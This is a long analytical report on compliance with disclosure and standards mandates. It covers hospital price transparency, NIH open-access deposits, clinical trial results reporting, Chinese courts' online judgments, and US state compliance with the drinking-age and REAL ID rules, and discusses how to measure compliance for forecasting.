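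On the other hand, warnings to some hospitals may have frightened others into complying, and CMS was already reviewing at least 200 hospitals a month before the April campaign. Nobody can separate these effects cleanly, because the rule binds nearly every hospital at once, leaving no comparison group like the one researchers used to study electronic records.

The gain in compliance also came mostly from the form of the files. PRA says hospitals improved on standard formatting and access, but in the 2026 review only 18% of hospitals gave dollar prices for at least half of their items. In November 2024, PRA had found sufficient dollar prices at 16.8% of hospitals, according to Hospital Management. PRA may have defined the two figures differently, but they suggest that patients could not look up many more prices than before, even though the compliance rate had more than doubled.

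### Which hospitals comply less

Ji and Kong found that compliance was 13 points higher at hospitals in chains than at stand-alone hospitals, and 13 points lower at hospitals without an intensive care unit. Teaching hospitals complied more often than others. Government hospitals complied less often, but the difference disappeared once Ji and Kong controlled for chain membership. Small hospitals told HHS OIG that they lacked resources and that their contractors had not helped enough.

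Money only partly explains compliance, because some hospitals also have a commercial reason to hide their prices. Ji and Kong found lower compliance where hospitals faced more competition, as one would expect if they feared rivals would use the figures. A study of prices for a skin cancer operation, *Mohs Surgery Price Transparency and Variability at Academic Hospitals*, cites earlier research in which the best predictor of a hospital's compliance was whether its neighbours complied.

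Hospitals that serve poorer patients seem likely to comply less, since they often have less money to spend on staff and software. But Ji and Kong did not measure patients' incomes, and their results on size and ownership are only indirect evidence.

Because CMS relied on complaints, it disproportionately reviewed large hospitals. Those with 300 beds or more made up 14% of hospitals but received 31% of enforcement actions through 2023, while those with fewer than 100 beds made up 58% and received 42%. CMS officials told GAO that the public may be more likely to complain about large hospitals. Still, nine of the first 27 fines went to hospitals with 30 beds or fewer, according to Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Hospital Price Transparency Fine Enforcement in 2025*.

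### Settling a forecast on "compliance"

Estimates differ on whether most American hospitals were complying with the price rule by early 2023. CMS's figure is above 50% and PRA's is below it. HHS OIG's estimate is 54%, but its margin of error includes 50%.

Relying on the regulator's assessment does not fully solve the problem. The American Hospital Association (AHA 2023) called CMS the official arbiter and cited its 70% figure as the share of hospitals in compliance. But CMS had warned that its criteria left out some requirements and could not establish whether a hospital complied with all of them. It concluded that at least 30% of hospitals were not fully compliant, so at most 70% were.

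A usable forecasting question should name who checks compliance, which hospitals and requirements are covered, the date, and which version of the rule applies. The version matters because a forecaster who expected steady progress in early 2024 could have been right about hospitals' behaviour and still lost the bet when the template changed. If the question leaves the measure open, the forecaster should estimate each plausible measure separately and then judge which one the person settling the bet will use. Here, the choice of measure would have mattered far more than sampling error, though it would hardly have mattered for a question about whether hospitals had posted a file at all.

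## Universities, open research papers and clinical trial results

Governments have also ordered universities to make research public, and have tried more ways to get them to comply than CMS did with hospital prices. NIH, the American medical research funder, first asked researchers to share their papers, then required it, and finally withheld grants. European and American rules require the sponsor of a clinical trial (the company or university responsible for it) to post the results on a public register. Compliance figures for paper sharing and trial reporting mostly count papers or trials rather than institutions.

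### A request, then a requirement

On 2 May 2005, NIH began asking its researchers to send each accepted manuscript to PubMed Central, its free online archive. By the end of the year they had deposited 1,636 of about 43,000 papers, or 3.8%, according to Open Access News' *NIH report to Congress* (2006).

*Instituting Change* (Parthasarathy, 2006) cites a survey in which 85% of NIH-funded authors had heard of the policy, but only 18% said they knew a lot about it and most were unsure which version of a paper their publisher let them post. The board of the National Library of Medicine thought the submission system was fairly easy to use, but concluded in February 2006 that the policy could not reach its goals unless deposit became mandatory.

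Congress made deposit of NIH-funded papers mandatory from April 2008. NIH (2009) estimated that its grants produced about 80,000 papers a year. It collected 19% of them between May 2005 and December 2007, and an estimated 56% in the first five months of the requirement.

The duty had barely changed, since a paper could still stay behind a paywall for twelve months, and NIH had no new fine to impose. But compliance was now a condition of the grant, and from 25 May 2008 anyone who applied for NIH money or reported on a grant had to give the archive's reference number for each relevant paper. NIH also made submission easier, for example by letting researchers delegate all of it to a co-author, so the legal duty may not explain the whole jump.

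### Why the early figures conflict

Some accounts put compliance under the voluntary policy at 4% and others at 19%. The 4% counts manuscripts submitted under the policy in its first eight months. The 19% counts papers "from all sources" over 32 months, probably including those that journals put in the archive on their own initiative. At 80,000 papers a year, 19% over 32 months is about 40,500 papers, but researchers depositing at the 2005 pace would have supplied only about 6,500. Journals more likely supplied most of the rest than researchers sped up a great deal without any new pressure. The 4% is therefore the better measure of how researchers respond to a request, and the 19% is the better measure of how much the public could read. Parthasarathy gave the 4% as a share of grantees, although NIH had counted papers.

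NIH had estimated 56% compliance for April to August 2008, but the journalist Richard Poynder, who questioned NIH about compliance in 2012, gave a rate of 49% by the end of 2008. The two figures nearly agree if the 49% covers the whole calendar year, because three months at 19% and nine months at 56% average 47%, but this is a guess about what NIH counted. Compliance could instead have fallen in the autumn of 2008, which seems unlikely given that it had reached 70% by the end of 2009.

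An outside check supports the 70% figure. *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* sampled journal articles from 2009 and found 72.4% of the NIH-funded ones in the archive.

### Holding back grants

By 2012 the compliance rate had reached only 75%. NIH told Poynder it wrote to researchers who had not complied but kept no statistics on these efforts. NIH had funded more than 228,000 grants in the previous five years.

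On 1 July 2013, NIH began the grant delays it had announced in 2012. A researcher's annual progress report now took its list of papers from an NIH database that showed whether each one complied. If a paper did not comply, the system sent an automatic email asking for evidence of compliance or a satisfactory explanation, such as the death of the paper's only author, so NIH no longer had to choose whom to pursue. The check was less effective for papers published after a grant's last payment.

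Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (2014) reports that compliance had risen from 75% to 82% by April 2014. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, had required free access to papers since 2006, but compliance was 55% in March 2012. The charity withheld 63 grant payments in a year, and compliance rose to 69%.

| Period | NIH's policy | Share of papers | What the figure counts |
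|---|---|---|---|
| May–Dec 2005 | Request | 3.8% | Manuscripts deposited under the policy |
| May 2005–Dec 2007 | Request | 19% | Papers from all sources |
| April–Aug 2008 | Requirement | 56% | Estimated monthly submissions |
| End of 2008 | Requirement | 49% | Possibly the whole calendar year |
| End of 2009 | Requirement | 70% | NIH's compliance rate |
| 2012 | Requirement | 75% | NIH's compliance rate |
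| April 2014 | Requirement, with grants delayed | 82% | NIH's compliance rate |

Manuscript submissions to NIH rose much faster than the compliance rate. *Public Funding and Open Access to Research* gives a monthly average of 5,158 submissions in 2012, 7,931 in 2013 and 7,057 in 2014. The 2013 average amounts to about 95,000 for the year, well above the 80,000 papers that NIH had estimated its grants produced. Some of the excess may reflect growth in the number of papers, but much of it was probably old papers that researchers deposited to release their grant money. A forecast of future compliance based only on the 2013 submissions would have been too high.

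Neither funder had a comparison group, and NIH also gave universities a new tool for tracking their papers in January 2013, which may have helped raise compliance. Still, the two funders, on different continents, began to withhold money at about the same time, and compliance rose at both. At NIH, it had barely changed for several years before that.

Publishers did some of this work for researchers. Alicia Wise of the publisher Elsevier estimated, in a comment on Poynder's article, that more than 60% of the manuscripts in the archive came from journals whose publishers deposit for their authors. The NIH policy does not bind publishers, but NIH explained that they deposit manuscripts because they want their articles to be visible, wish to help their authors or prefer to control which version appears. A rule is easier to meet when someone else has a reason to do the work, which probably helps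 explain why NIH's rate got as high as it did.

### Immediate release from 2025

GAO's *Federal Research* (2026) reports that the public could read 87% of about 1.1 million NIH-funded publications from 2015 to 2024 for free. This is the newest rate, but it does not continue the series above, because a paper may be free on a journal's website without being in the archive. *Top health research funders' guidance on selecting journals for funded research* cites a 2018 study that used a similar measure and found that 90% of papers funded by NIH and Wellcome were free to read in 2016. The two figures come from different databases, but they suggest that access levelled off at just under 90%.

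The same 2018 study covered 12 funders in North America and Europe, whose average over nine years was 62%. Canada's health research agency reached only 55% in 2016, although it had its own archive. The researchers concluded that funders with low rates enforced their policies less and gave less practical support.

NIH has since removed the twelve-month delay it used to allow. Papers that journals accept on or after 1 July 2025 must be free on the day of publication, according to Becker Medical Library's *NIH Public Access Policy for Publications*. NIH had planned to start in December 2025 but brought the date forward.

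The change may make compliance much more expensive. Under the old rule, a researcher could publish in a subscription journal, pay nothing and release the paper a year later. Almost all the commercial publishers that GAO interviewed said they would now offer federally funded researchers only options that carry a charge. The average charge in 2024 was about $3,025 in fully open journals and $4,072 in subscription journals that sell open access article by article. Grants can cover these charges, but NIH has proposed limiting them. An NIH official told GAO that researchers could instead look for journals that allow free deposit. *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy* (Ryus, King and Melnick, 2026) raises the concern that some researchers will not be able to afford to publish.

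GAO's 87% covers only papers from before the change. The compliance rate could well fall at first, as PRA's rate for hospital prices did after the template changed. A small sample of papers from one NIH programme gives some idea of the risk. All of Us, which collects health data from volunteers for researchers to use, already required papers to be free to read immediately, but had told its researchers it was not enforcing this. *The All of Us dataset in scientific research* found that 24 of 72 papers were missing from the archive, not counting eight still under a publisher's delay.

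### Trial results on the European register

The second rule concerns clinical trial results. A doctor who sees only the successful trials of a drug will think it works better than it does, so regulators want every result posted, whether or not a journal publishes it. Since 2004 sponsors have had to list nearly all EU drug trials on a public register, and a 2012 guideline told them to post results there within twelve months of a trial's end. Because the software was late, the final deadline became 21 December 2016.

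*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) used a copy of the whole register downloaded in January 2018. Results were due for 7,274 trials, and 3,601 of them (49.5%) had results. Companies had reported results for 68.1% of their due trials, while non-commercial sponsors, mostly universities and hospitals, had reported results for only 11.0%.

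Sponsors' experience seems to matter as well as their type. The quarter of trials whose sponsors ran the most trials had a reporting rate of 77.9%, against 18.4% for the quarter whose sponsors ran the fewest. The gap between companies and other sponsors remained after Goldacre and colleagues adjusted for this, so sponsor size alone does not explain it.

Faults in the register make the 49.5% figure less certain. Sponsors had marked another 3,392 trials as finished without giving an end date, so nobody could tell whether results were due. Only 22% of the otherwise eligible trials in this group had results, and counting them all as due would lower the overall rate to about 41%. A further 5,754 trials were complete in some countries but not in others, and 63% of those had results. Including both groups gives a rate of about 49%, although some trials in the second group were probably still running.

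### A letter from Parliament

In January 2019 the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to more than fifty British universities and other public bodies that sponsor trials, asking them to post all missing results on the EU register by that summer. The chair also announced a later public hearing where sponsors that still had not complied would have to explain themselves. The committee could not fine anyone, and sponsors were already required to report their results.

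Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, followed 20 universities, chosen mainly because they received the most public money for medical research. On average, the universities had posted results for 29% of their due trials in October 2018 and 91% in June 2021, when five had reached 100% and none was below 70%.

The 29% gives every university equal weight, and many had almost no trials to count in 2018. Liverpool, Cambridge and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine each had one unreported trial and no others, so each counted as 0%. Southampton had no trials due. When all the trials are pooled, the universities had reported 119 of 232 (51%) in 2018 and 737 of 796 (93%) in 2021, a rise of 41 percentage points instead of 62.

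But the pooled figure for 2018 is probably too high. The number of due trials more than tripled in under three years, which is hard to explain by newly finished trials. A trial counts as overdue only if the university has marked it as complete, so universities had probably left many finished trials open on the register and corrected them after the letter. The number of trials with results rose by 618, and this count is not affected by the problem.

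Both counts imply that, very roughly, 6% of the unreported trials had results posted each month. That is faster than the 4% of hospitals that began complying with the early price rule each month, by CMS's test. But posting old results is mostly paperwork, and a university can clear a backlog once without changing how it runs later trials.

The universities' written policies improved much less than their reporting. Keestra and colleagues scored the policies out of seven against World Health Organization benchmarks, such as requiring that every trial be registered and a summary of its results posted. The mean score rose from 2.8 in 2018 to 4.6 in 2020, but only six universities met every benchmark. Six others still had no written requirement to post the drug trial results that the EU rule covered.

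Policy strength was also a poor guide to reporting. Birmingham had one of the two best policies in 2018, with six points, but had reported only 2 of its 13 due trials. Southampton scored zero in both years, yet by 2021 it had reported 7 of 8. Southampton's case is the reverse of decoupling, in which an institution adopts a rule on paper without changing its practice. Imperial College London did not change its policy, but it told Keestra and colleagues that it had started running workshops and sending researchers reminders when results fell due. Its reporting rate rose from 26% to 96%.

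Keestra and colleagues attribute most of the rise to political pressure. One of them works for TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, but the counts come from a public tracking website that Goldacre's team built. The study has no control group, and campaigners and academics were also pressing the universities in the same years. The tracking website, which lists each sponsor's overdue trials, was new in 2018.

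The best available comparison is a separate assessment of 26 major European research institutions, which had reported results for 28% of their trials on average, almost the same share as the British universities at the start. This suggests that British universities would not have reached 91% without some local pressure, but nobody matched the two groups or measured how the European institutions had changed over time. The figures for the 20 British universities also exclude the many British academic trials that hospitals formally sponsor.

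### Trials the letter did not mention

British universities also register trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, especially non-drug trials, which the EU register does not accept. The letter did not cover trials registered there. Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 1,634 trials from 30 universities that had finished more than 395 days earlier. In October 2020, 21 months after the letter, only 166 of them (10.2%) had results on the registry, and 26 of those were on time.

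The same universities cleared their backlog on one register and largely ignored the other. This supports the idea that the letter caused the rise, because a general shift towards openness should have improved reporting on both. But the law also differed. Only four of the trials on the American registry had broken American law, and neither British nor EU rules required results for the rest. Legal duty can't be the whole explanation, because the EU duty was already in force before the letter, when non-commercial sponsors across Europe had reported only 11% of their trials. The universities seem to have responded where they faced both a legal duty and public pressure. The American gap may also be smaller than it looks, because a trial can appear on both registers and have results on only one.

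Some American universities have posted more trial results than the law required. Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025), in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, looked at 1,091 trials from seven universities that finished between 2014 and 2017. By their count, the law required results for only 92 of these trials, but 500 (46%) had results on the registry. The share ranged from 34% at UC Davis to 61% at UC Irvine. The 92 may be too low, because in February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to trials from 2007 to 2017. Even so, these figures are a reason not to assume that institutions always do the minimum.

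### American fines that nobody had paid

Since 2007, American law has allowed fines for failing to report clinical trial results. With inflation, the maximum for each overdue trial had reached $14,724 a day by 2025, or about $5.4 million over a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can impose these fines, had not yet issued any by October 2025, when Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues published their survey of American academic centres, *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

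For most of the first decade, the rules were incomplete. The regulation that specifies which trials are covered and how to handle breaches came out only in 2016, and results from the first trials under it were not due until 2018. It is also hard to tell who has broken the law because, as Goldacre and colleagues point out, the registry has no field that marks a trial as covered, and many exempt trials have no certificate to prove their exemption. The FDA would have to establish the facts of each trial before it could defend a fine.

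The procedure also gives sponsors several chances to comply before daily fines begin. The FDA can send a preliminary notice and then a formal one, after which a sponsor has 30 days to post the results. Keyes and colleagues consider the FDA's formal letters effective, which may mean that few cases reach the fines. The agency has also preferred persuasion, and on 30 March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA described this as an extra step that gave them a chance to comply voluntarily before it considered further action (FDA, 2026).

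The FDA's own analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to be covered. An independent tracker, cited by Malički and colleagues, showed that 78% of trials had results in April 2025 (20,039 of 25,691), leaving 22% without. The registry does not identify covered trials, so the two counts rest on separate guesses about which ones are. Both show far more reporting than the first two studies of the American law, which had found results for one in five trials by 2018. Reporting therefore seems to have improved a lot without any fines.

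Part of the explanation may be that universities hired people to register trials and report results. In 2023, Keyes and colleagues surveyed academic centres that had answered a similar survey in 2016–17. The share with a written policy on reporting results had risen from 35% to 68%, and median staffing for registration and reporting from 0.08 to 0.5 of a full-time employee. Only 162 of the 249 centres replied the second time, including every large federally designated cancer centre, so the true increase is probably smaller. Public embarrassment also played a role. The news site STAT published compliance figures for 40 named institutions, and a follow-up in 2020 found large gains at the same institutions.

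The British committee threatened universities only with a public hearing, and 7% of trials at 20 universities remained unreported. That is a smaller share than among all American sponsors, whom the FDA can fine $14,724 a day. The groups are too different to compare closely, but the British universities had good reason to expect a hearing, while American sponsors had little reason to expect a fine because the FDA had not issued one in nearly two decades.

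## Chinese courts and the order to publish judgments online

China's Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, eventually loosened its disclosure rule, whereas CMS and NIH made theirs stricter over time. From 1 January 2014 it required all Chinese courts to upload their judgments to one national website, China Judgments Online. Uploads reached 19.2 million in 2020. The court then restricted publication, and uploads fell to 5.1 million in 2023.

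### The order and the courts it bound

Before 2014 most courts could choose whether to post judgments, though a few provinces, such as Henan, had already ordered their courts to post them. *Judicial Transparency as Judicial Centralization*, by Chen, Liu and Tang, found that only 7.5% of 2013 cases were on the national site, even though courts could add old judgments later.

The 2014 rule exempted cases involving state secrets, personal privacy or crimes by minors, and disputes settled through mediation. Courts could also withhold any judgment they considered "inappropriate" to publish. The revised rule of October 2016 barred them from posting divorce judgments. It also required them to post the case number and a reason for most judgments they withheld, but few did so. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023) found only one provincial high court,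 Jilin's, that consistently gave this information for its whole province. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the missing judgments the courts had a right to withhold, so figures for how much is online are only a rough guide to compliance.

Chinese courts form a single hierarchy, but they depend heavily on local government. Chen and colleagues explain that local Communist Party committees control which judges are appointed and promoted, and that local governments have provided much of the courts' funding, although the central share has grown since 2009. A local court may therefore be reluctant to enforce a debt that would bankrupt an important local firm. The Supreme People's Court wanted judgments online partly so that it and the public could catch such favouritism, and this gave some local courts a reason not to post them.

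The rule set no penalty for courts that failed to post. According to Liebman and colleagues, officials generally treated posting as a "soft target" that did not count in their formal evaluations. But some places were stricter. Henan ranked its courts on disclosure, and researchers who visited courts elsewhere found that uploads rose sharply at the end of each quarter, just before an evaluation.

### Estimating what is missing from case numbers

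China does not systematically publish the number of cases each court handles, so researchers estimate it from the case numbers on published judgments. Every year, each division of a court, such as the one for first-instance criminal trials, numbers its cases in order from 1. If a division has published cases 1, 2 and 4, case 3 must exist too.

The harder problem is guessing how many cases came after the highest published number. Allied statisticians faced the same problem in the Second World War, when they estimated German tank production from serial numbers. Miller, Sharma and Yang (2024), in *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories*, give the standard estimate:

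N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Here N is the estimated total, m is the highest number seen and k is how many numbers were seen. The formula assumes that the gap above the highest number is as long as the average gap below it. Below m there are m − k missing numbers, spread over k gaps, so the average gap is m/k − 1. Adding that to m gives N.

Suppose a court division has published 60 judgments, and the highest case number among them is 100. Forty lower numbers are missing, an average gap of 0.67 per published judgment. Adding that average to 100 gives an estimated total of about 101 cases, of which the division has published about 60%.

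The formula works well if the published judgments are close to a random sample of the year's cases. Hiding a few sensitive cases scattered through the year has little effect on the estimate. But if a court stops uploading in October, its highest published case number will come from an October case. The estimate will miss most of the cases from the last months of the year, and the court will look more open than it is. The formula can't be used for a division that has published no judgments.

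In *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, Wu and Yang's team applied the method to more than 140 million judgments from 3,638 courts. To test it, the team collected 110 actual totals from courts' work reports and from internal statistics for Henan. The median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative cases. (Administrative cases are mostly lawsuits against government bodies.) Half of the errors were larger than that, but even a 9.5% error would change a court's estimated publication rate only slightly. If a court has published 40 of its 100 cases, the estimated rate would be 44% if the estimated total were 9.5% too low, and 37% if it were 9.5% too high.

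### How much the courts published

In the first three years of the rule, courts published fewer than half of their cases.

| Cases | Share online | Source of the total | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2014 | 39.4% | Provincial courts' annual reports | Chen and colleagues |
| All, 2015 | 44.5% | Provincial courts' annual reports | Chen and colleagues |
| All, 2016 | 47.9% | Provincial courts' annual reports | Chen and colleagues |
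| Criminal, 2013–18 | 68% | Estimate from case numbers | Wu and Yang |
| Administrative, 2013–18 | 57% | Estimate from case numbers | Wu and Yang |
| Civil, 2013–18 | 40% | Estimate from case numbers | Wu and Yang |

The two sets of figures are consistent, because civil cases far outnumber the rest and pull the overall rate down. Both include cases the rule exempted in the denominator, so both understate compliance. Mediation is the largest exemption that researchers have measured. *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* (Liebman, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) uses internal statistics for Henan, where mediation settled 110,134 of 685,890 cases in 2014. Leaving those cases out raised the average court's publication rate from 41% to 52%.

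But some cases produce more than one document. One county court in Henan posted 9% more documents than it had cases to decide, so Liebman and colleagues treat their estimates as upper bounds. After both corrections, a large share of the judgments that should have been online probably weren't.

Exemptions probably also explain some of the gap between civil and criminal cases, since family disputes and most mediated cases are civil. They are a less obvious explanation for the 43% of administrative cases that were missing. Wu and Yang suggest that political sensitivity may have contributed to those omissions.

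Publication varied even more by region. In 2016 the rate was about 71% in Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, and 16% in the southern island province of Hainan. Courts in coastal provinces tended to publish more than those in the west, and rates in Xinjiang and Tibet were often much lower.

### Why some courts published more

Tang and Liu (2019), in *Mass Publicity of Chinese Court Decisions*, used more than 40 million judgments to compare three explanations for these differences across provinces: pressure from higher authority, the development of local markets, and public trust in the courts. They concluded that pressure from higher authority was decisive and that market development had a limited effect. They partly rejected the idea that trust and openness reinforce each other.

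Chen and colleagues, including Tang and Liu, studied whether central authority might work through court presidents who had previously worked in the central government. In 2014–16, eight of the 31 provincial high courts had such a president. The share of cases published in those provinces was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than in the others. After adjusting for wealth, market development, caseload and other differences, the gap was about 10.5 points, with a wide margin of error (roughly 2 to 19 points). The two groups differed little on cases from before 2014, when posting was voluntary, which suggests that these presidents were better at carrying out the order and had not simply gone to more open provinces.

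After 2014, the extra gain was concentrated in provinces whose court presidents came from other central agencies, and there was no clear extra gain under presidents who had worked at the Supreme People's Court itself. If loyalty to the top court explained the gain, we would expect the reverse. There are only eight such provinces, though, so these subgroups are very small.

Pressure from provincial authorities also can't explain why courts within the same province differed so much. In Henan in 2014, the share of cases that courts put online ranged from 14% to 83%, although the provincial high court gave them all the same instructions. Courts in richer counties did not publish more than those in poorer ones, so Liebman and colleagues doubt that money was the main constraint. Lawyers and judges told the researchers that court presidents differed in how much they cared about disclosure and the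 annual rankings.

By 2016, the 55 Henan courts with a public work report had published 54% of their cases, up from 42% at the same courts two years earlier. Rates at individual courts still ranged from 26% to 93%. In mid-2016, Henan introduced software that uploaded every judgment automatically unless the judge gave a reason for withholding it and a senior judge approved, so the 54% reflects only part of the software's effect.

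Courts that published more of their cases tended to post more divorce judgments, and some of those with the highest publication rates kept posting them after the 2016 ban. Each forbidden judgment raised a court's publication rate just as a required one did, so a ranking based on that rate rewards violations as well as compliance.

Deliberate censorship is harder to measure. Henan lawyers said that cases involving politically connected people were often missing from the databases. Courts cited the "inappropriate" clause or admitted that the case was a collective dispute in only three of 2,472 written explanations for withholding a judgment. But courts that withheld judgments for political reasons would have had little reason to say so, which makes this weak evidence against the lawyers' account.

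### The top court retreats

In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court began what it called "optimizing" publication. Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023), a translation of a December 2023 statement, gives the court's own figures. Uploads fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 14.9 million in 2021, 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.11 million in 2023, a drop of 73% in three years.

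Chinese courts concluded 45.3 million cases in 2023, according to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2024), its annual report to the national legislature. Uploads that year equaled about 11% of that number. The ratio is rough because some uploads were of older cases, but it is far below the 48% of 2016. Extending the 2014–16 trend in a straight line would have given about 78% for 2023.

Judgments in lawsuits against the government almost disappeared from the site. In October 2023 it held 556,353 of these administrative judgments from 2019 but only 854 from 2022. He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, put the total for 2022 at more than 670,000, according to Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* (2023). By that figure, courts had published about one in 800. Between 2019 and 2022 the number of criminal judgments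 online fell by 88% and civil judgments by 66%.

Wu and Yang report that more than 600,000 older criminal judgments also disappeared from the site between 2020 and 2021. A court that posted its cases on time in 2019 could therefore look in a later count as if it had never complied. For a rule like this one, a forecaster needs to record both the date of the count and the year of the cases.

The Supreme People's Court gave three reasons for the change. The site was hard to search, companies were harvesting its data, and publication hurt people's privacy, for example when employers rejected applicants who had been in labour disputes. The privacy complaints are credible, but they don't explain why publication fell much further for suits against the government than for civil cases, which also contain a lot of personal information. Many commentators outside China think the court wanted to hide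 embarrassing cases from foreign scrutiny. Liebman and colleagues studied the deletions and found a wider mix of motives, including concern for the courts' image at home, their relations with other state bodies and fear of copycat crimes. Officials sometimes removed all cases involving a type of crime because a few were sensitive, even though most were routine.

The top court could also end public access and still monitor local courts. A leaked order from late 2023 required courts to upload all judgments since January 2021 to an internal database closed to the public. If the original aim was mainly to monitor local judges, as Chen and colleagues argue, the internal database would achieve much of that, although nobody outside the courts could check the results.

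The Supreme People's Court attributed the fall in uploads to its own risk screening and new publication standards. Its totals don't separate the judgments that local courts withheld from those the centre told them not to post, so the fall doesn't show that local courts disobeyed the 2014 order. A low compliance rate is no longer evidence of resistance once the centre stops wanting a rule obeyed. Forecasts of compliance therefore have to allow for the chance that the centre drops or weakens its own rule, as the White House did when it replaced its first order on federal agencies' use of AI.

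### A partial recovery

After a public outcry, China's top court promised in January 2024 to publish more judgments, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top court pledges more transparency after sharp drop in judgments*. Courts posted over 8.1 million judgments between January and November 2024, 67.3% more than in the same months of 2023, according to Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024).

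The recovery seems to have lasted, but it is far from complete. The site held 143 million judgments in mid-December 2023 and more than 166 million in July 2026, a net gain of about 9 million a year. That is less than half of what courts uploaded in 2020. Wu and Yang note that it is still unclear whether all regions and types of case have recovered equally.

Some local courts, meanwhile, had become more secretive than the centre wanted, replacing judges' names with "XXX" and removing case numbers from the judgments they posted. In January 2026 the Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). The missing case numbers would have made the site harder to use. They would also have made it harder to audit, because researchers need them to estimate how many judgments a court has withheld.

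### Rules on AI in courts

Some central judicial bodies have also begun to regulate how courts use AI. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, issued rules in 2020 (Resolution 332) and new ones in 2025 (Resolution 615). To measure compliance with such rules, researchers would need to list the AI tools each court uses and check each tool against the rules.

Counts of how often judges use AI can't replace such a check. China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* reports that about 655 judges in Suzhou used an AI assistant on 132,000 cases in January 2024. That is about 200 cases per judge that month, so the count probably includes very light use. The assistant reviews case files and drafts legal documents, and the figures don't show how carefully the judges checked its drafts.

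## American states: secure driving licences and sex-offender registers

The US Congress can't order states to comply the way China's Supreme People's Court could order lower courts to publish their judgments, so it uses money and pressure on the states' residents. Every state raised its drinking age to 21 within four years of a 1984 law, but fifteen years after the deadline for the federal standard on sex-offender registers, only about a third had met it.

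### What Congress can demand of a state

The ban on commanding the states rests on two Supreme Court decisions. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down a clause that made states take ownership of low-level radioactive waste produced within their borders if they did not arrange its disposal, because both options were federal commands. It upheld another part of the same law that offered states money. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the ban from state legislatures to state and local officials. The Court held that Congress could not make local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers for a federal programme.

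Congress can still regulate people and companies directly and displace conflicting state laws, as recent proposals to override state AI laws would do. It can also attach conditions to federal grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court upheld the drinking-age condition on highway money, partly because a state that refused would lose only a small part of that money.

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) limited the financial penalties Congress can use to make states comply. The Affordable Care Act told states to extend Medicaid to more poor adults or risk losing all their Medicaid funding, including the money for existing patients. That funding was typically more than 10% of a state's budget, and Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". In *South Dakota v. Dole*, the state stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget. The Court declined to say where between those two figures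 persuasion becomes compulsion, so Congress can't be sure how large a penalty it may use.

Judges can also block conditions that the executive adds to grants. Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement* reports that a federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the Trump administration from making public safety grants depend on states' cooperation over immigration.

### The drinking age

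On 17 July 1984 President Reagan signed a law that withheld part of a state's highway money if people under 21 could buy alcohol there. The cut was 5% from 1 October 1986 and 10% a year later. Nearly half of the states already had a minimum age of 21, and most of the others changed their laws before the first cut. Texas and Wisconsin did so on 1 September 1986. Wyoming was last, on 1 July 1988.

The clustering of state changes just before the first cut suggests that the money mattered, although road-safety campaigners were pressing states to raise the age at the time. The demand was also easy to meet, because a state had to pass one bill and give up some alcohol tax revenue but did not have to buy a new computer system.

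Even so, Louisiana's compliance was partly nominal. Its 1987 law forbade people aged 18 to 20 to buy alcohol, but bars could still sell it to them without penalty until the mid-1990s.

### REAL ID: which states met the standard

The REAL ID Act of 2005 sets minimum standards for state driving licences and identity cards. Most of the attackers of 11 September 2001 had boarded their planes with state-issued cards. States can choose not to meet the standards, but federal agencies must then refuse their cards, so residents can't use their licences to board a domestic flight or enter many federal buildings.

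To issue cards that comply with the REAL ID Act, a state must check each applicant's identity, date of birth, Social Security number, address and lawful status. It must also keep copies of the documents, vet the staff who make the cards and let other states consult its driver database. It may still issue ordinary licences if they are marked as not valid for federal purposes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the Act, counted nearly 100 requirements in late 2015. States had followed some of them for decades, but could not meet others because the network for sharing data had not been built.

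The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its detailed rules on 29 January 2008, just over three months before the first deadline of 11 May. No state met the deadline, and DHS gave all of them more time. Some states had already refused to take part. Maine's legislature prohibited participation in 2007 and Arizona's did so in 2008, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. Opponents objected to the privacy risk and to the cost, which fell on the states.

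The table sets the number of states that DHS judged compliant beside the share of all licences and identity cards that met the standard.

| Date | States judged compliant | Share of cards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | None | Not measured |
| March 2013 | Nearly half | Not measured |
| October 2016 | About 24, including territories | Not measured |
| September 2020 | All 50 | 38% |
| April 2021 | All 50 | 43% |
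| January 2024 | All 50 | 56% |
| Early 2025 | All 50 | About 60% |

The number of compliant states seems to have hardly changed between 2013, when *Nearly Half of All States Now Deemed Compliant with REAL ID* (Security Magazine, 2013) reported the DHS figure, and late 2016. Official lists made progress look better than it was. In late 2015 DHS named only Minnesota and American Samoa as non-compliant and listed the other 54 states and territories as "Compliant/Extension". The Cato Institute pointed out that more than half of those 54 were listed that way because they had extensions.

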